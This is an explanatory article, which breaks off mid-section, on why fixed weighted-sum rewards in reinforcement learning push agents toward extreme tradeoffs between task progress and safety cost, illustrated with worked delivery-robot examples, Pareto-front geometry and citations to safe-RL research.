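# Why fixed weighted-sum rewards push agents to extreme tradeoffs between task and safety

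## What is a fixed weighted-sum reward, and what counts as an extreme tradeoff?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. An agent might steer a simulated car, move a robot around a building or write a chatbot's replies. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a public introduction to the subject, describes the agent's aim as making the total of these rewards, called the return, as large as possible. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the rewards are added up, such as one match for a game-playing program or one working day for a delivery robot.

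A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and training changes the policy to increase the return. A policy can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or stochastic, choosing its action at random. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto covers both cases by defining a policy as giving every possible action a probability in each state. The environment can also vary by chance (a corridor is crowded on Monday and empty on Tuesday), so designers usually judge a policy by its average return over many episodes.

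A reward that counts only task progress leaves out any damage the agent does along the way. Safety researchers therefore record a second number, the cost, which rises each time something unsafe happens. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, a robot has to cross a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. Each time it hits the clutter, the environment adds to a cost that is kept separate from the task reward. Each policy then has two totals, a task return and a cost.

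Standard learning algorithms expect one number. The simplest way to give them one is to subtract:

training reward = task reward − λ × cost

Here λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the penalty weight, a number of zero or more that the designer picks before training and keeps fixed. The result is a fixed weighted-sum reward. Much of the literature calls the method linear scalarisation, because it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a single number, a scalar. Some papers, such as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), use two weights that sum to 1. Only the notation differs, so a weight of 2/3 on the task and 1/3 on safety ranks policies exactly as λ = 0.5 does.

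The same subtraction holds for totals and averages. If a policy has average task return R and average cost C, its average score is R − λC, because multiplying each step's cost by λ and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then multiplying. Only R and C therefore affect how the policy ranks.

Much of the method's appeal is that the designer can combine the rewards in advance and train with any ordinary single-objective algorithm, which is the first reason *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for its attraction. Weighted sums are also used outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against using them for hard requirements, but concede that they fit standard training pipelines, need little beyond a differentiable formula and add almost no computation to each training step.

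### The penalty weight as an exchange rate

If the task return counts parcels and the cost counts near-misses with people, then λ is the number of parcels that one near-miss cancels. At λ = 0.5, a policy that delivers one more parcel but causes two more near-misses scores the same as before. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining, where the weights are the market prices of different minerals and the weighted sum is the money value of the haul.

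OpenAI's researchers describe the weight on safety as a fine. A self-driving car earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start of training and never changes it. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy even after the fines.

The penalty is the same for the first near-miss of the day and for the tenth. A site manager who can accept five near-misses but not six can't express that limit through λ, which only sets the penalty for each one. One of Ramirez and colleagues' main complaints is that the coefficient sets a trade-off and determines the level of safety only indirectly. In their example, a neural network had to run with at least half of its parameters switched off. A search that repeatedly halved the range of possible coefficients took seven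 training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about agents in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They argue that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the outcome the final policy reaches, and that choosing the weights amounts to designing one reward to cover every requirement at once.

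Designers do get the rate wrong, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning for driving has long included safety in the reward only as a penalty for collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions to compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total.

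They then calculated how often a car would have to complete its trip for driving to score as well as staying parked. If a completed trip is worth 10 points, a crash −90, and staying parked 0, driving breaks even when nine trips in ten succeed, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. A reward with these values would favour driving for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted the real break-even rates into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident figures. None of the nine required a car to be safer than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have favoured driving with a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for that driver.

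One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. The designers of the others had a possible excuse, because a heavy penalty early in training, when the car still drives badly, can teach it to stay put and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a better policy or phase the penalty in openly, without making the permanent objective lenient. Still, the hazard is real. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, explains that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Designers have no formula for turning a desired level of safety into the right weight before training starts, so in practice they guess and adjust. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had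 started from a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms by hand until the car behaved acceptably.

### Three delivery robots

A small example with made-up figures lets the reader check every claim by hand. A robot delivers parcels around a busy site. One episode is one day, and a near-miss is any moment when the robot comes dangerously close to a person. The robot can work in three ways, each of them a policy, and for convenience we will call them three robots.

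| Robot | Parcels per day (task return) | Near-misses per day (cost) | Within the site's limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Careful | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | No |

The careful robot has more near-misses than parcels because it is slow. It spends longer among people for each parcel, and its caution on each metre of corridor doesn't make up for the extra time. The numbers are daily averages, and each robot's results vary little from day to day. The site allows at most 5 near-misses on any one day, which is stricter than a limit of 5 per day averaged over the month.

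Given that limit, the manager can easily choose the careful robot, which does some work while staying within the limit. The fast robot exceeds the limit, and the idle robot is useless. However, R − λC does not include the limit.

### Pareto-optimal outcomes and corner solutions

When each policy has two totals, one policy isn't always clearly better or worse than another. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both totals and strictly better on one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome dominates it, so any improvement on one objective means a loss on the other. The Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes.

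All three robots pass the test. Moving from idle to careful gains 3 parcels and adds 4 near-misses, and moving from careful to fast gains 7 parcels and adds 6. Each robot that delivers more parcels also has more near-misses, so none of the three dominates another. A fourth robot with 2 parcels and 6 near-misses would fail because the careful robot delivers more parcels with fewer near-misses. No sensible designer would want the fourth robot, however they weighed parcels against near-misses.

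That verdict holds only among these three ways of working. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, define the front more broadly to include policies that act at random. Under their definition, the careful robot would not be on the front, because a robot that worked fast on four days in ten and stood idle on the other six would average 4 parcels with the same 4 near-misses as the careful robot. But it would break the site's limit on every fast day, so the manager has reason to keep the careful robot on the list.

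An extreme tradeoff, or corner solution, is an outcome at one end of the front, where one objective is wholly given up for the other. The idle robot is at one end, with perfect safety and no deliveries, and the fast robot is at the other, working as it would if near-misses carried no penalty. An extreme can be sensible, as when people refuse to drive in dangerous weather. It is a failure when the designer wanted a compromise, one was available, and training still ended at a corner.

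### A vertex need not be a corner

People who work with weighted sums often say that these sums "always go to the corners", but this claim conflates two ideas, and only one of them is true in general.

Each policy's outcome can be plotted as a point, with average near-misses on the horizontal axis and average parcels on the vertical axis. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions (finitely many states and actions, rewards that count for less the later they come, and some chance of starting in any state), the achievable outcomes fill a convex polytope, which with two objectives is a polygon with no dents. They also prove that deterministic policies achieve its vertices, or corners.

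A weighted sum therefore always has a best policy at a vertex. Any point of the shape is a blend of its vertices, and because R − λC is linear in R and C, the blend's score is the same blend of the vertices' scores. An average can't exceed its largest input, so some vertex scores at least as high as the blend. If two neighbouring vertices tie for the best score, every point on the edge between them has that score too.

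A weighted sum is bound to favour an extreme only when no vertex lies between the two ends of the front. Suppose that the careful robot delivered 6 parcels a day, still with 4 near-misses. At λ = 1 it would score 6 − 4 = 2, while the idle and fast robots would both score 0. The careful robot would then be a vertex in the middle of the front, a compromise that a fixed weight can select. A task with many states may have many such vertices, and a designer can then reach quite moderate behaviour by adjusting λ. Too high or too low a weight would still select one of the ends, but that is an ordinary tuning error.

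On the plot, the straight line from the idle robot to the fast one is at 4 parcels when near-misses are at 4. The actual careful robot delivers 3 parcels, so it sits one parcel below the line. The three points form a triangle with the careful robot as one vertex, but that vertex is on the wrong side of the line. It would come first only under a reward that favored near-misses and penalized parcels. Roijers and colleagues warn of this confusion in a footnote on the term "convex hull", which in geometry includes every outer point of a set but in their field includes only the points that are best for some set of weights. Between the idle and fast robots, the vertices that matter are those on the side of more parcels and fewer near-misses, and the table has none.

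So a designer who wants the careful robot can write a reward that counts both parcels and near-misses, try every possible λ, and find that either the idle robot or the fast robot scores highest each time. Why does a formula that seems to balance task and safety so often produce one extreme or the other, and what can a designer do about it?

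## Why can some compromises not be selected by any choice of weights?

The careful robot delivers 3 parcels a day and has 4 near-misses, so it scores 3 − 4λ. The idle robot scores 0 at every λ, and the fast one scores 10 − 10λ. A fixed weight λ selects the careful robot only if that robot scores at least as high as both others.

The robot that delivers 3 parcels with 4 near-misses scores 3 − 4λ, where λ is the penalty per near-miss. To score at least as well as the idle robot, which scores 0, it needs 3 − 4λ ≥ 0, so λ can be at most 0.75. To score at least as well as the fast robot, which delivers 7 more parcels with 6 more near-misses, it needs 3 − 4λ ≥ 10 − 10λ, so λ must be at least 7/6 (about 1.17). No λ meets both conditions, so no choice of weight selects this robot.

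| λ | Idle | Careful | Fast | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Fast |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Fast |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.1 | Fast |
| 1.01 | 0 | −1.04 | −0.1 | Idle |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2 | −2.5 | Idle |

Any penalty heavy enough for the careful robot to outscore the fast one also makes the idle robot outscore both. The best policy therefore goes straight from fast to idle at λ = 1, the switching weight, where those two tie. Two outcomes tie when λ equals their difference in task return divided by their difference in cost, here 10 parcels over 10 near-misses. Raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01, a 2% change, takes the robot from ten parcels and ten near-misses a day to none of either.

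Setting λ to exactly 1 doesn't select the careful robot either, because it scores −1 while the other two score 0. Such ties are also rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that with two objectives, all but a countable set of weights give at most one outcome the top score. (The members of a countable set could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a weight drawn at random from an interval will practically never be one of them.) The proof assumes almost nothing about the options, which could be three robots or every setting of a neural network. Near the switching weight, though, the winner's lead is tiny. At λ = 0.99 the fast robot leads the idle one by a tenth of a parcel, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best score could end with either.

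### Lowering a line onto the outcomes

The same result is easier to see on the plot from the previous section, with near-misses on the horizontal axis and parcels on the vertical. All the outcomes with some score s satisfy R − λC = s, or

R = s + λC

The outcomes with score s lie on a straight line with slope λ that meets the vertical axis at s. A higher score gives a parallel line higher up. If the line starts above every point and moves down without tilting, the first point it touches has the highest score for that λ. Geometers call the line in this position a supporting line, because it touches the set and leaves all of it on one side.

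Changing λ changes the slope of the line. At λ = 0.5 the line is shallow and comes to rest on the fast robot, and at λ = 2 it is steep and comes to rest on the idle one. At λ = 1 it rests on both, with the careful robot one parcel below it. Because of that gap, a line lowered at any slope touches the fast or idle robot first, so no λ selects the careful one.

The blend from the previous section, 40% fast and 60% idle, averages 4 parcels and 4 near-misses, so it scores 4 − 4λ. The better of the fast and idle robots must score at least that much. The careful robot scores 3 − 4λ, so at every λ it scores at least one point less than the better of those two.

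This argument doesn't depend on the particular figures. An outcome that lies below the straight line between two others always loses to at least one of them, by no less than its vertical distance from the line. Only outcomes on the upper left edge of the hull, the shape formed by a string pulled tight around all the points, can score highest.

Specialists call an outcome supported if some choice of weights makes it best. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for this kind of optimisation, gives the matching definition of an unsupported outcome: a Pareto-optimal one that no weighted sum can produce. The careful robot is unsupported. (Definitions of "supported" conflict somewhat across the literature, as Bachtler (2026) notes in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, a collection of proofs for results that people in the field treat as known.)

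Bachtler asks, for each outcome, which weights make it best. No weights make an unsupported outcome best. The weights that make any other outcome best form a convex set, which is a single interval when there are two objectives. So if λ = 1.2 and λ = 2 both give an idle robot during tuning, every weight between them does too, and searching that range won't find a compromise.

Raising λ also never makes the selected policy less safe. Suppose one policy is best at some weight and another is best at a higher weight. If the second had more near-misses, raising the weight would have lowered its score more than the first's, so it couldn't have overtaken the first. A designer who sees too many near-misses is therefore right to raise the penalty, but the selected policy may stay the same over a wide range of λ and then change abruptly to a much safer one.

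### The condition for a compromise to win

The version of the careful robot that delivers 6 parcels a day, which won at λ = 1 in the previous section, beats the idle robot when 6 − 4λ > 0, or λ < 1.5. It beats the fast robot when 6 − 4λ > 10 − 10λ, or λ > 0.67 (rounded). Any weight between about 0.67 and 1.5 therefore selects it.

The difference between the two cases lies in how many parcels each additional near-miss buys. Put three outcomes in order of cost and call their totals R₁ and C₁, R₂ and C₂, R₃ and C₃. The middle one is best when

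(R₃ − R₂) / (C₃ − C₂) ≤ λ ≤ (R₂ − R₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

The right side is the slope of the step from the safest outcome to the middle one, and the left side is the slope of the step from the middle to the riskiest. A λ can fit between them only if the first step is at least as steep as the second, so that risk has diminishing returns. With 6 parcels, the slopes are 1.5 and then 0.67. With the original 3, they are 0.75 and then 1.17, so no λ fits, because each extra near-miss gains more parcels between careful and fast than between idle and careful. With more than three outcomes, a compromise must pass this test against every pair made up of one safer and one riskier outcome.

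A compromise that passes the test may still be hard to select in practice. At 4 parcels both slopes equal 1, and the careful robot ties with the other two only at λ = 1. At 4.2 parcels it wins, but only for λ between about 0.97 and 1.05. A designer who tried 0.9 and then 1.1 would get a fast robot and then an idle one, and could easily conclude that no weight gives anything in between.

### A speed dial instead of three robots

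The problem can also arise when a robot can be adjusted smoothly, rather than having only three fixed ways of working. Suppose the designer can set any speed v from 0 to 1, and the task return equals v. Whether a fixed weight can select an intermediate speed then depends on how the cost rises with speed.

First let the cost be v². Going from standstill to a crawl adds almost no risk, and the last bit of speed adds a lot. The score is v − λv². Its slope is 1 − 2λv, which is zero at

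v = 1/(2λ)

For λ up to 0.5, this formula gives a speed of 1 or more, so the best choice is full speed. Above 0.5, the best speed falls smoothly as λ rises, to 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.25 at λ = 2. Every speed above zero is best for some λ, so designers can get any of these speeds with a fixed penalty.

Now let the cost be the square root of v, so that a crawl at 1% of full speed already has 10% of the full cost. The score is v − λ√v. With u = √v, this becomes u² − λu, an upward-opening parabola, which always reaches its maximum over an interval at one end. Standing still scores 0 and full speed scores 1 − λ, so full speed is best when λ < 1 and standing still is best when λ > 1. Every speed is Pareto-optimal, because going faster always increases both task return and cost, but no weight selects a speed between the two ends.

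*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on computing the best layout of material in a structure, restates a theorem that every Pareto-optimal outcome can be selected by some weight if two conditions hold: anything halfway between two allowed options is also allowed, and each quantity to be minimised is a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The speeds from 0 to 1 meet the first condition. The second holds for v² but fails for √v, whose graph bulges above such lines. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since some problems that fail them also have fully reachable fronts.

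The square-root cost creates a further problem for an agent that learns by small adjustments. The score falls as v rises from 0, reaches its lowest point at v = λ²/4, and then rises. At λ = 1.5, the lowest point is at a speed of about 0.56. Standing still is best, with a score of 0 against −0.5 for full speed. But an agent that starts training at speed 0.7 and takes only small steps that improve its score will speed up until it reaches full speed and stay there, while one that starts at 0.4 will slow to a halt. A designer can use the switching weight to determine which policy scores highest, but training may end at the other one.

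Even with the well-behaved cost, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced speeds. Suppose the designer uses two weights that sum to 1 and tries nine evenly spaced safety weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which correspond to λ from 0.11 to 9. The first three all give full speed, and the last three all give less than a quarter of it. Only the middle three give speeds in between, of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.33.

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach every part of the Pareto front only when the front has the right shape, which engineers already knew. It also explains why evenly spaced weights fail to give evenly spaced outcomes even on such a front. The weight fixes the slope at which the line touches the front, so it controls position only indirectly. Where the front bends sharply, a wide range of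 weights leads to nearly the same outcome.

### What makes the returns to risk increase

The square root in the last example is artificial, but several ordinary features of tasks have the same effect.

One cause is a fixed risk that the robot takes on whenever it goes out, however many parcels it delivers. Say a robot has 2 near-misses a day just getting from its charging dock to the loading bay and back, and another 0.8 for each parcel. Ten parcels then bring 10 near-misses, as for the fast robot, and five bring 6. The score for delivering n parcels is n − λ(2 + 0.8n), and the score for staying at the dock is 0. Once the robot is out, each parcel changes the score by the same amount, so the best number of parcels is either ten or none, and the switch again comes at λ = 1. The careful robot has a related weakness, because moving slowly means spending more time among people for every parcel,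 and driving gently doesn't remove that exposure.

Some compromises are unavailable simply because a job can't be divided. A robot that carries a pallet halfway across the site and stops has had half of the near-misses and earned nothing. That is worse than leaving the pallet where it was, so it isn't on the Pareto front. With one pallet, the only real options are to move it or leave it, and no choice of weights can produce a third.

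Even with many small identical jobs, no weight makes a compromise the single best option. If each job earns r and adds c to the cost, then k jobs score k(r − λc). The agent scores highest by doing as many jobs as it can when r − λc is positive, and by doing none when it is negative. Intermediate numbers of jobs are technically supported outcomes because they tie for best at λ = r/c, but both extremes are also part of that tie.

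A fixed weight can select intermediate compromises again when the agent's choices vary in risk. For example, a robot may have ten parcels for ten addresses, where the safest delivery adds 0.1 near-misses, the next 0.3, the next 0.5, and so on up to 1.9. Delivering all ten still causes 10 near-misses. If the robot can choose its addresses, a fixed weight makes it deliver a parcel only when λ times the parcel's near-misses is less than the value of one parcel. At λ = 1, it delivers the five safest parcels, with 2.5 near-misses. At λ = 0.7, it delivers seven, with 4.9. The k safest parcels add 0.1 × k² near-misses in total, so near-misses grow with the square of deliveries, as with the speed dial, but in steps. A single weight works well when an agent has many separate choices with different ratios of reward to risk. A driving agent that can slow down at blind corners and keep its speed on empty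 roads has such choices, provided it can tell the two apart.

Less obviously, risk can saturate. The first accident often does most of the damage that a designer counts, because the day is already spoilt or because the record only shows whether an incident happened. Further risks then add little to the total. A small calculation shows how much this effect depends on the way the training set-up counts incidents.

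### Twenty exposures, counted three ways

An agent can expose itself to a hazard up to 20 times in an episode. Each exposure earns one unit of task reward and carries an independent 10% chance of an incident. The agent chooses the number of exposures, n, in advance. A designer who wants some work done at moderate risk might hope for about five exposures, which leaves a 59% chance of an episode without an incident.

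| How incidents count | Average score for n exposures | λ at which the best n drops from 20 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for every incident | n − λ × 0.1n | 10 |
| One penalty for an episode with any incident | n − λ(1 − 0.9ⁿ) | about 22.8 |
| The first incident is penalised, ends the episode and forfeits that exposure's unit | (9 − λ)(1 − 0.9ⁿ) | 9 |

If every incident is penalized, each exposure earns 1 and incurs an average penalty of 0.1λ, whatever else happens, as in the case of many identical jobs. So the best policy takes every exposure when λ is below 10 and none when λ is above 10.

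With at most one penalty per episode, the chance of incurring it after n exposures is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 10% for one exposure, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. The first ten exposures add 65 percentage points of risk and the next ten add only 23, for the same task reward. Each further exposure adds less risk than the one before, so the curve of outcomes lies below the straight line between its endpoints. At λ = 22, full exposure scores about 0.7, no exposure scores 0, and ten exposures score −4.3. The best choice switches from full exposure to none where 20 units of reward equal λ × 0.878, at λ ≈ 22.8.

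In the third version, the agent reaches each new exposure only if all the earlier ones passed cleanly. Each exposure earns one unit with 90% probability and incurs a penalty of λ with 10% probability, for an average of 0.9 − 0.1λ. The agent should continue for as long as it can if this average is positive, and never begin if it is negative. Surviving one exposure changes nothing about the next, so the agent has no reason to stop partway. The switch between these two policies happens at λ = 9 instead of 10 because the agent loses the unit on the fatal exposure.

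Except in an exact tie, none of the three ways of counting makes five exposures optimal, or any other number between 0 and 20. The effect of a given weight also depends on the way of counting. At λ = 15, the best agent avoids the hazard entirely under the first and third versions but takes all twenty exposures under the second. A designer who copies a penalty weight from one project to another without checking how each counts incidents can therefore turn an agent that avoids the hazard into one that takes every exposure.

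The second version changes if the agent can watch for incidents and revise its plan, because exposures after the first incident carry no further penalty. At λ = 22.8, the best such policy takes seven exposures and stops if none causes an incident, but goes on to take all twenty if one does. This policy is technically intermediate, but few designers would want it. The other two versions don't change, because in the first an incident doesn't affect later penalties, and in the third the agent has nothing left to revise.

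### Straight preferences

The same behaviour appears in consumer theory when two goods are perfect substitutes, meaning that a buyer will always exchange one for the other at the same rate. A driver who considers two brands of petrol identical buys only the cheaper one, and switches completely when the prices cross. On a graph of the two goods, the combinations that such a buyer likes equally well form straight lines. For most pairs of goods they form curves, because someone with plenty of bread and little cheese will give up more bread for a slice of cheese than someone with plenty of both. People with these preferences tend to buy some of each good.

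A fixed weighted sum treats parcels and near-misses as perfect substitutes. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls it "fully compensatory", meaning that a big enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on the other. A stable compromise requires curvature in either the preferences or the set of achievable outcomes. A weighted sum makes the preferences linear, so the curvature has to come from the task, and the tasks in the last two sections either have no curvature or curve in the wrong direction. The other option is to use a curved scoring formula. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) points to results that relate how sharply a scoring function curves to which Pareto-optimal outcomes it can select.

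Whether it matters that the careful robot can't win depends on what the manager wants. In some tasks the weight is a real price, like the mineral prices in the mining example. If the site paid an insurer the value of 0.9 parcels for each near-miss, and cared about nothing else, the fast robot would gain the value of 1 parcel a day and the careful one would lose the value of 0.6, so the manager would have no reason to choose the careful one. Under a true constant price, an unsupported outcome is never the best one. But the manager's limit of five near-misses a day is not a constant price.

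Roijers and colleagues describe software for people who can't state their weights in advance. It first discards every policy that no choice of weights would make best, then lets the user choose from the rest. If the software assumes a weighted sum, it discards the careful robot, and the manager chooses between an idle robot and a reckless one without learning that the careful one existed.

*ParetoChat* traces the weighted-sum method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh, and by 1997 Das and Dennis were calling its inability to reach some compromises well known. Reinforcement-learning researchers had made the same point about their field by 2008. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé later called it a fundamental limitation, since a designer rarely knows the shape of the front beforehand. One of their test tasks, a treasure hunt, has a front that sags everywhere.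 *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a case closer to the delivery robot, in which an agent should finish as quickly as possible while keeping its average on another objective above a threshold. The best policy lies off the hull, so no weighted sum can find it, a result the paper mentions only "for the sake of completeness". Yet weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine objectives in such problems, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

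Most of these papers call a front convex when it bulges outwards, towards more parcels and fewer near-misses, and concave when it sags, because the terms describe the region behind the front. A mathematician describing the front as a curve on the robot plot would call the first shape concave and the second convex.

For reinforcement learning, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that any policy that is best for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. A weighted sum with λ above zero therefore never selects a policy that another one dominates. With λ = 0 it might, because two policies with equal deliveries tie even if one has more near-misses. Every Pareto-optimal policy is also best for some weights if policies may act at random, but this can fail if policies must be deterministic.

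## Does allowing the agent to randomise remove the problem?

Randomising removes only part of the problem. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to decide how it will work can reach average outcomes that none of the three ways of working gives alone, and some of those averages beat the careful robot's. But a fixed penalty can't select any particular one of these averages, because they score best at only one weight, where they all tie with the idle and fast robots. The site's limit also applies to each day, and a good average doesn't show that the robot met the limit every day.

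### How randomising fills the gaps

A mixture is a policy that picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. If a robot works fast for a whole episode with probability q and otherwise stands idle, it averages 10q parcels and 10q near-misses per episode. As q rises from 0 to 1, these averages move along a straight line from the idle robot's results to the fast robot's.

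Many trained agents instead randomise at every step, drawing each action with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This doesn't have the same effect as tossing a coin once each morning. Suppose a robot at its dock can stay or go out at each step, and once out it stays out. After every step there is a 10% chance that the day ends, so a day lasts ten steps on average. A robot that always leaves at once averages ten steps outside, one that always stays averages none, and a morning coin toss between the two gives an average of five. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at every step it spends at the dock, it averages 9.1 steps outside, because it keeps getting new chances to leave and never returns.

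To reproduce the morning coin step by step, the robot has to match how often it takes each action over the day. Under the morning coin, it makes an average of 5.5 choices at the dock per day (ten if it stays, one if it leaves), and 0.5 of them are choices to leave. It therefore has to leave with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step at the dock. This gives the same averages as the morning coin, with 5.5 choices at the dock and five steps outside.

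The same conversion works in any Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in an environment, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The quantities that matter are the visit frequencies, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state. For every state they obey a bookkeeping rule:

visits to the state = chance of starting there + arrivals from all states

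Each arrival term is a visit frequency multiplied by a fixed number, the chance that the action leads to this state. The robot starts at the dock, which counts as one visit, and chooses to stay there five times, with a 0.9 chance of success each time. The rule at the dock is therefore 5.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5.

These rules are linear equations, so the average of two solutions is another solution. In a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári explains that every solution without negative entries belongs to some policy, which we can recover with the same division that gave 1/11. Task return and cost are also linear, since each is a sum of visit frequencies multiplied by rewards or costs. The average of any two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable, which makes the set of outcomes convex.

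According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023), researchers had believed for more than a decade that agents that act step by step produce non-convex sets of outcomes, and had blamed this for the failures of weighted sums. The paper proves that the set is convex, and notes that the result also follows from work on visit frequencies that goes back to the 1980s.

If only averages count, the Pareto front is now the whole line from idle to fast, and the careful robot is not on it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for any scoring formula that rewards every improvement in an objective, a best policy can always be built by mixing Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, with no more policies than objectives, so two are enough here. Replacing the weighted sum with a curved formula therefore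 wouldn't help the careful robot, because some mixture of fast and idle would still score higher on average parcels and average near-misses.

### Why a fixed weight still goes to the ends

Once the designer fixes λ, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward, and such a process always has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Roijers and colleagues use this fact to show that, under linear weights, the designer can consider only policies of that kind without losing anything, even if the agent is free to randomise or remember its history. So an agent trained at a fixed λ gains no reward by randomising.

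Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions. One earns 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second, and the other earns 0.8 and 0.2. Any random choice between them has expected rewards that add up to 1, so with equal weights every policy scores 0.5. With any other weights, the best policy takes the same action every time. As the previous section noted, weighted sums cover the whole front once policies may be random. But in this example only equal weights make the mixed policies optimal, and they make every other policy optimal too, so the designer would have to find every optimal policy to get the one they wanted.

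Lu and colleagues use a slightly richer case with two states and two actions. From their figures, we can calculate that an agent starting in the first state has three deterministic policies on the front, with totals of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). If the two weights sum to 1, the first policy is best when the first objective's weight is below 1/6, the second when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when it is above 1/2. The middle policy is a compromise that a designer could find easily. Every other point on the front needs a weight of exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2, where it ties with all the other points on an edge of the polygon. Lu and colleagues conclude that such weights are useless in practice because the designer doesn't know them, the smallest error produces a policy at a vertex, and even at the exact weight the algorithm returns an arbitrary policy from the edge.

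*Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites the convexity result to justify training one network that turns each set of weights into a policy, because solving the weighted problem for every set of weights finds the whole Pareto set. That is correct as long as "solving" means finding all the best policies for each set of weights. A network that returns only one policy per set can't cover a straight edge of the front, where every point is optimal for the same weights. On a smoothly curved front, like that of the speed dial whose cost was v², each point has its own weights, so the method can work. Robots with continuous controls may well have fronts like that, at least in places.

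### Three regions, a third of the time in each

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a small task with a simple required behaviour that no choice of weights produces. An agent moves between a hub and two regions, A and B. From the hub it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in A, at least a third in B, and otherwise as much time as possible in the hub, so the only solution is to spend a third of its time in each place.

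The agent has two options in each place, and if it chooses between them with a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place in the long run. A deterministic policy without memory can't do this, because it always leaves the hub in the same direction and so misses either A or B. But an agent with memory can do it without randomising, by repeating the six-step cycle hub, A, A, hub, B, B, which includes two steps in each place.

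If a weighted reward replaces the requirements, each step in the hub earns 1, each step in A earns one weight, and each step in B earns another.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Best schedule | Share of time in hub, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Shuttle between hub and A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Shuttle between hub and B | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | Stay in A | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1.05 | 1.1 | Stay in B | 0, 0, 1 |
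| 1 | 1 | Every schedule ties | Any |

Giving A and B the same weight doesn't help. At 0.9 each, the best schedules all spend half the time in the hub, which leaves half for A and B together when they need two thirds. Only weights of exactly 1 and 1 put the required schedule among the best ones. But the agent then earns 1 per step whatever it does, so every other schedule ties with it, including staying in A forever. The reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call it a tautology that the right policy is among the best ones in this case, and knowing this doesn't help anyone find that policy.

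They also point out that the task is realistic, since patrols, inspection rounds and shared machines often have to divide their time in fixed proportions. The delivery robots' problem arose because the compromise lay below the line between two extremes. Here the compromise is on the front and the agent can reach it, but a fixed weight still fails because the front is flat around it.

### The right weight doesn't identify the right policy

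In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the goal is to maximise task return subject to limits on one or more costs. The usual way to solve one starts by adding each limit to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Szepesvári calls it the scalarisation fallacy to believe that ordinary reinforcement learning could then solve the CMDP if someone supplied the correct multipliers.

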